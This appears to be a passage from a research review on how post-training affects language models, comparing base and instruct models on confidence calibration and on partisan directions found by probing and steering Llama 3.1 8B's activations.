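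SFT can also make calibration worse. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports a calibration error of 13 points for a Pythia base model and 36 for Dolly, a version of it fine-tuned on instruction data. But low calibration error alone is a poor goal. The Pythia models in this study were well calibrated largely because they had low confidence and got most questions wrong. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has no calibration error, but its answers don't help anyone choose between them.

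The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, also improves when a model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the six pairs, it still got worse, from 0.153 for the base models to 0.232 for the instruct models with the template. The gain in accuracy therefore didn't make up for the overconfidence. Developers have no obvious reason to want this change, so the base model is a reasonable standard for implied confidence.

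The base model is a weak reference point for stated confidence, because the base models' average error was already 39.3 points. Post-training added 21.5 points, more than it added to the error in implied confidence, but the relative rise was only 55%. The test is also unusually hard, because it presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, and three of the four were wrong. A model that always stated complete confidence would have an error of 75 points.

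Models also stated different confidence in the same answer depending on who seemed to have given it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the answer from the assistant's message to the user's, the average error in stated percentages fell by 17.9 points, which was most of the difference between the instruct and base models. In GPT-5.2, the error fell by 8.7 points. Much of the apparent damage to stated confidence therefore depends on the prompt.

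Instruct models may still represent their uncertainty internally, even if they don't express it accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for confidence, found in the activations of base models, can steer the confidence that their instruct versions state. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from base models to recalibrate post-trained ones.

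### Political stance inside and outside the model

When a chat model presents both sides of a contested question, researchers can also describe the change as political neutrality. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for this change in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as well as in its outputs. Tam used about 190,000 tweets by members of Congress to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an author's party from the Instruct model's activations. A random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. The partisan score is

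s = h · w

where h is the model's activation in layer 18 and w is the direction that the probe learned. Positive scores lie on the Republican side and negative ones on the Democratic side.

Tam then gave the base and Instruct models 84 sentence openings, on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.500 | 1.253 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
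| Instruct | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The standard deviation fell by 70% and the range by 77%. The range is less reliable because it depends on only two prompts. The outputs changed too. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, and called abortion access a right. The Instruct model described the Medicare proposal and summarised arguments about abortion. Tam concludes that RLHF leaves the partisan direction inside the model but stops it from shaping the text.

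The 70% figure calls for some caution because it covers all of Llama's post-training, not just RLHF. The probe also learned its direction from the Instruct model, and Tam warns that the base model's scores along that direction may not have a partisan meaning. A probe trained on the base model might find a different direction and a different spread. If only the Instruct model received a chat template, the identical markers around every prompt might also have made its activations more alike.

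Even the direction of the change depends on the measure. The mean internal score moved towards the Republican side, while the open-ended outputs became balanced. Tam traces most of the Instruct model's positive mean to the average position of the congressional tweets, and some of the rest to a formal, list-like style that was more common in Republican tweets. Other studies, which make models agree or disagree with political statements, usually report a left-leaning bias, possibly because their tests don't allow a balanced answer. Giving both Llama models such a test would check that explanation.

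### Why internal and output scores differ in size

One reason is that text doesn't change in proportion to activations. The standard deviation of partisan scores that Tam measured is 70% lower in the Instruct model than in the base model. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve, and that a model takes a side whenever its score is more than 0.2 from the mean. The base model would then take a side on 39% of prompts and the Instruct model on 0.4%, a fall of 99%. If the threshold were 0.05, the rates would be 83% and 48%, a fall of 43%.

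Post-training can also change how later layers use an activation. Tam tested this by steering both models in the same direction d with the same strength α, which changes the partisan score by

(h + αd) · w − h · w = α(d · w)

Steering worked equally well on both models by the internal score, which doesn't depend on what they go on to write, but only the base model's text became clearly partisan. With a vector associated with attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally.

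Tam describes the link between the partisan direction and the Instruct model's text as severed. That seems too strong, because earlier work that Tam cites reversed the same model's stance by pushing its activations along the full partisan direction. The link may instead be so weak that small pushes have no visible effect. An output score better reflects what people see in ordinary use. An internal score can be a sign that a behaviour might return under unusual conditions, but confirming this requires changing the activations and checking the resulting text.

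The base model is not a neutral standard for political stance. It continued openings about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union in each organisation's own voice. It was predicting what kind of document the words came from, so the spread of its scores depends heavily on which 84 openings Tam chose. Developers probably want the tuned model to list several perspectives on abortion instead, but doing so on evolution, another of Tam's subjects, could be a fault. Deciding which departures from the base model are biased requires a standard outside both models, such as a survey of users or a written policy on contested topics.
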